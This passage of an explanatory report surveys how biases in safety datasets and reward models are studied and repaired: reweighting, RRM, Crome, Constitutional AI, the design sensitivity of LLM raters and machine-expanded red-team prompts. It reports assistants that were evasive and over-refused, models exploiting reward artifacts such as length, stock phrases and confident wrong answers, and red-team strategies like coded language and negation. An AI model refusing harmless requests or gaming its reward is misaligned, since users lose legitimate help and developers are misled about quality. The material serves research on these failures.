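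| NLI with an added clue that usually rules out one label | 68.1 | 70.4 | 77.3 | 77.9 |
| HANS (BERT) | 62.4 | 69.2 | 67.9 | 66.2 |
| Questions about images | 39.2 | 40.1 | 39.9 | 52.1 |
| SQuAD with distracting sentences | 42.5 | 41.6 | 47.2 | 51.8 |
| Trivia questions about places | 41.2 | 40.1 | 44.4 | 47.8 |

The scores in the last column are somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the strength of the penalty by looking at the test scores. The last method also scored lower than ordinary training on ordinary SQuAD questions, where the shortcut works (75.9 compared with 80.6).

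This method only works on shortcuts that someone has already identified, because the biased model has to be trained on them. For safety data, the biased model might receive only the names of social groups in a prompt, or only the prompt's opening words. This could make the main model less likely to refuse a request just because it mentions Muslims.

Clark and colleagues conclude that reweighting also needs at least a small number of items in which the shortcut fails. In the second row of the table, the clue ruled out one of three labels in 97 per cent of items. The biased model gave the correct label a probability of about one half almost every time, so nearly all items received the same weight.

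Reweighting a dataset cannot add cases that nobody wrote. Anthropic's workers made no attempt to misuse the assistant's ability to program, so there are no such attacks to give more weight. If a dataset has ten prompts about fraud, giving each a weight of 100 makes them count as much as a thousand prompts, but the model still trains on only ten ways of asking.

### Reward models that ignore the prompt less

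A reward model can learn to prefer long answers or stock phrases without considering the prompt. One reason is that both responses in a preference pair normally answer the same prompt, so the model can often predict the choice from the responses alone. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind paper on robust reward models, adds pairs that can't be judged without the prompt. In each new pair, at least one response was written for a different prompt. If the other was written for the prompt shown, it is labeled the winner. If neither was, the pair is labeled a tie.

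In the simple reward model described earlier, a stock phrase that won 80 per cent of 1,000 comparisons had a weight of 1.39. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss. Adding 1,000 ties in which only one response contains the phrase would lower its share of wins to 65 per cent and its weight to about 0.62. The extra pairs weaken the phrase's influence even though nobody has identified it as an artifact.

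Liu and colleagues started with 700,000 preference pairs. They then took a random half of the possible new pairs and added those on which an ordinary reward model was clearly wrong, bringing the total to 2.4 million. Average accuracy on RewardBench, a test of whether reward models prefer the better of two responses, rose from 80.6 to 84.2 per cent, but accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6 to 90.6 per cent. Language models trained with the new reward model wrote shorter answers, averaging about 1,720 characters instead of 2,420.

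The researchers also added "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the preferred responses in the training data. The ordinary reward model then tended to select responses with this phrase, and the new reward model did so less often. This is good evidence that the method can reduce a reward model's preference for a phrase that spread through a dataset for reasons unrelated to quality, as a phrase copied from a brief might.

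The labelling rule suits safety data less well. Liu and colleagues assume that even the rejected response is an acceptable answer to its own prompt, but in a red-team pair it may be instructions for making a bomb. The rule ranks these instructions above a polite refusal borrowed from another conversation, although the refusal would be a better reply. The rule should help with harmless prompts, because it ranks a real answer above a borrowed refusal.

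Later work tries to teach reward models what should matter as well as what should not. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes *Crome*, a method in which a language model lists qualities such as factual accuracy and rewrites answers to make them better or worse on one quality at a time. The researchers also add ties by pairing responses with an unrelated question. They compared Crome with RRM, using a different and smaller source of preference data than the original RRM study. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench's safety items.

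| Experiment | Ordinary reward model (%) | RRM (%) | Crome (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, Gemma-2 9B | 78.5 | 83.9 | – |
| Srivastava and colleagues, Gemma-2 9B, comparing two responses at once | 77.5 | 74.7 | 87.1 |
| Srivastava and colleagues, Gemma-2 9B, scoring each response separately | 69.3 | 73.1 | 84.1 |
| Srivastava and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B, comparing two responses at once | 74.0 | 75.3 | 82.2 |

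RRM improved safety judgments in three of these four experiments but made them worse in one. Crome did better each time, and helped select safer responses without many more refusals of harmless prompts. But Crome relies on a language model to determine what makes an answer good. If that model rates a refusal as safer than a careful explanation, the rewritten pairs could teach the same preference.

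*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) corrects a reward model's scores while the model is in use, but the developer must first list the features to correct for, such as length, exclamation marks and bold text. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) presents a method that needs no such list. The method's scores varied less with answer length than those of two older methods that target length directly.

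### When one bias replaces another

Removing one bias from a reward model can make the language model exploit another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a reward that subtracted points for length. They trained four models at each of three penalty strengths.

| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of a response (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
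| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Trivia questions answered correctly (%) | 56 | 41 |

The penalty shortened the answers, as intended. But the model also became more confident and less accurate, perhaps because careful qualifications make answers longer. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so a developer who checked only that test and answer length would have considered the repair a success.

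Lamparth and colleagues prove that tests on a fixed set of responses can't always distinguish a successful repair from one that moves the problem elsewhere, even if the testers know the true quality of every response. A language model trained with the repaired reward may write responses quite different from those in the test set. Developers therefore have to train a language model with the repaired reward, or at least use the reward to select among a model's responses, and then check other features of the output. The researchers suggest checking at least length, confidence and flattery.

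They reviewed 30 published works on reducing such biases, and none reported enough evidence to rule out that one unwanted feature had been replaced by another. This doesn't mean the methods failed. Twelve of the works showed that language models improved overall, but did not report what happened to other unwanted features. For safety data, a repair that penalises "I'm sorry" could leave a model that avoids the phrase but evades the question in some other way, which counting apologies would not reveal.

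### Replacing raters with written principles

Anthropic had a language model produce new harmlessness labels, a bigger change than repairing the existing ones. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) explain in *Constitutional AI* that their earlier assistant was often evasive because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive responses to harmful requests. The researchers also wanted principles that people could read, since nobody can summarise the combined effect of tens of thousands of labels, and they wanted to be able to change the goal without collecting new human labels.

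For "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback", researchers wrote 16 principles for revising answers and another 16 for comparing them. In the first stage of training, a model trained only to be helpful answered a red-team prompt, often harmfully. The researchers then asked it to criticise its answer according to a randomly chosen principle and rewrite it. In one example, the first answer recommends an app for getting into a neighbour's wifi, while the revision calls hacking the wifi an invasion of privacy and warns of legal trouble. The model made four revisions for each prompt, with a new principle each time, and the researchers fine-tuned a fresh model on the revisions.

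In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two responses to each prompt, and another model uses one of the principles to choose the better one. The researchers record the second model's probability for each option as the label, so the labels reflect how close each decision was. They train a preference model on these labels and human labels for helpfulness, then use it for reinforcement learning as before.

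Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant less harmful than the earlier one at a similar level of helpfulness, and it was almost never evasive. But the researchers had also given the workers a new instruction to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one if both were equally harmless. Under this instruction, the assistant trained on human harmlessness labels beat the purely helpful one on harmlessness by much less than in the earlier paper. The researchers attribute this mainly to the new instruction, though they had also hired workers from a different company. Part of the new assistant's advantage may therefore come from instructions that favored the kind of non-evasive answers it was trained to give.

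With too much training, the assistant became overly harsh or gave a new stock response, telling people that they were "valid, valued, and cared for" even when they had only asked a question about race. Rewriting some principles to discourage overreactions seemed to help. The model had exaggerated a pattern favoured by its written instructions, much as the earlier assistant had exaggerated one favoured by its raters. This time, Anthropic could edit a few sentences and generate all the labels again, which would have been slow and expensive with human raters.

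Constitutional AI also kept some of the old data. Of its 182,831 red-team prompts, 42,496 came from people who had worked under the brief that did not define harm. A language model wrote the rest after being shown a few examples. If people had overlooked a type of attack, the model had no example of it, though it might still have produced one. The prompts for criticising and comparing answers also contained examples, and Bai and colleagues do not report whether the model copied them.

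Written principles also leave room for interpretation. In one of its principles, Anthropic asks the model which response is less harmful and tells it to choose what a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would say. This is more guidance than the crowdworkers had, but it still doesn't define harm, so the model has to rely on associations from its training, whereas human raters would have used their own opinions. OpenAI also had models apply written rules after its problems with raters, and it too must decide how much detail to put in them.

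### The prompt as a new brief

If a model replaces human raters, the design of its task can affect the labels just as a screen layout affects people's. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, tested this with the 3,000 tweets from the earlier experiment on five human layouts. Seven language models labelled every tweet for hate speech and offensive language. The definitions stayed the same, but the researchers varied three things, which gave twelve designs:

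- whether the model judged both labels together, and in which order, or in separate requests
- whether it saw one tweet at a time or six
- whether it also had to state its confidence

Each combination of model and design was run three times. Repeating a combination gave very similar labels, with a median kappa of 0.91. When the design changed but the model stayed the same, the median fell to 0.76. A developer who checks a model only by rerunning it with the same design would therefore overestimate how stable its labels are.

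The share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5 to 53.0 per cent across all combinations of model and design. Much of this variation came from the choice of model. GPT-5.4 applied the label to 18.6 per cent of tweets on average, and GPT-4o-mini to 39.8 per cent. Changing the design to show six tweets at once lowered the share labelled offensive by 5.9 percentage points. The same change raised the share labelled as hate speech in three models and lowered it in four, so no single correction for hate speech would work for all of them.

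The labels varied more across designs than human raters' labels did across their five layouts. The fairest comparison leaves out the six designs that included a request for confidence, since no human layout included one. The table shows the standard deviation, which measures how far the shares typically are from their average.

| Label | Human layouts (percentage points) | Model designs without confidence (percentage points) | Ratio |
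|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 3.3 | 4.6 | 1.4 |
| Hate speech | 2.7 | 5.1 | 1.9 |

The human layouts and the model designs differed, so the ratios don't show that models are generally more sensitive than people. But testing a brief on people clearly won't show how a model will respond to it. Asking about both labels together lowered the share of tweets that people marked as offensive by 6.0 points and raised the share that models marked as offensive by 2.7 points.

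Reiter and colleagues call this variation "instrument uncertainty". With 3,000 tweets, the usual margin of error for the share of offensive tweets is about 1.5 percentage points either way. Including variation from the choice of model and design raises it to 12.8 points. Labelling more tweets with the same prompt would shrink only the 1.5-point margin.

Asking the models to state their confidence did not solve the problem. A model's stated confidence was much closer to how often it agreed with its own other labels than to how often it agreed with people, and asking for confidence changed some of the labels.

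The study probably misses some of the variation because the researchers did not change the wording of the instructions. They also did not train any models on the labels, so the effect on a finished safety model is unknown. As with tired raters, a general shift towards strictness may affect choices between two responses less than it affects labels given to single responses.

Using a model in place of raters therefore moves the problem of how instructions are worded into the prompt, where it is easier to study. A developer can run the same items through a dozen prompts in a day and see which labels change, but with human raters they would have to pay for every rating again. Anthropic varied the prompt by choosing randomly among 16 principles, so no single wording decided all the labels. The researchers thought this made the preference model more robust, but all 16 principles came from the same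 small group of people.

### Expanding human prompts by machine

Models can also write the prompts. In *From Seed to Harvest*, Quaye and colleagues used 1,000 prompts from the Adversarial Nibbler competition as seeds. From participants' notes on how the attacks worked, they identified seven strategies, such as coded language, negation and replacing blood with something that looks like it. Four language models then each wrote five variants of every seed for each strategy. From each set of 20, the researchers kept the four that differed most in meaning. The models refused a few requests, so the result was 27,650 new prompts instead of the planned 28,000.

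Expanding the seeds into new prompts took about twelve hours of computing, while collecting the seeds through the competition had taken months. The number of locations mentioned rose from 58 to 535. To measure how evenly the prompts covered them, the researchers used Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of all mentions that go to location i. Entropy rose from 5.28 to 7.48. This is like going from about 39 equally common locations to about 179.

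Some of this gain comes from having 27 times as many prompts. One of the seven strategies was also to replace places with other places, so the models were following instructions when they added locations. But models given only the seeds still produced a set with 186 locations, so they added some variety without being told to.

It is less clear whether the new prompts are as effective as the old ones. Three automatic classifiers checked the images for unsafe content:

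| Classifier | Images from human prompts flagged (%) | Images from expanded prompts flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 41.1 | 30.8 |
| Stable Diffusion safety filter | 15.4 | 36.3 |
| Q16 | 18.4 | 11.7 |

Two of the success rates fell by a quarter or more and one more than doubled, although Quaye and colleagues call them comparable. The comparison also favours the human prompts, because participants chose which images to submit, while the new prompts had one attempt with each image generator. The classifiers may not be very reliable. NudeNet, which looks for nudity, flagged 31 per cent of images based on seeds about bias, close to the 36 per cent it flagged for sexual seeds.

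The seeds still determine much of what the expanded dataset covers. The researchers balanced four types of harm, so sexual content no longer dominates, but they did not add a fifth. All seven strategies came from what participants had already tried. Quaye and colleagues warn that a narrow set of seeds may lead models to repeat or amplify its biases, and that models may rely on stereotypes when they write about cultures they know little about. Changing a prompt's setting from London to Lagos tests the same idea in a new place, but testing a new kind of harm requires someone to write a seed for it or name it in the instructions to the model.
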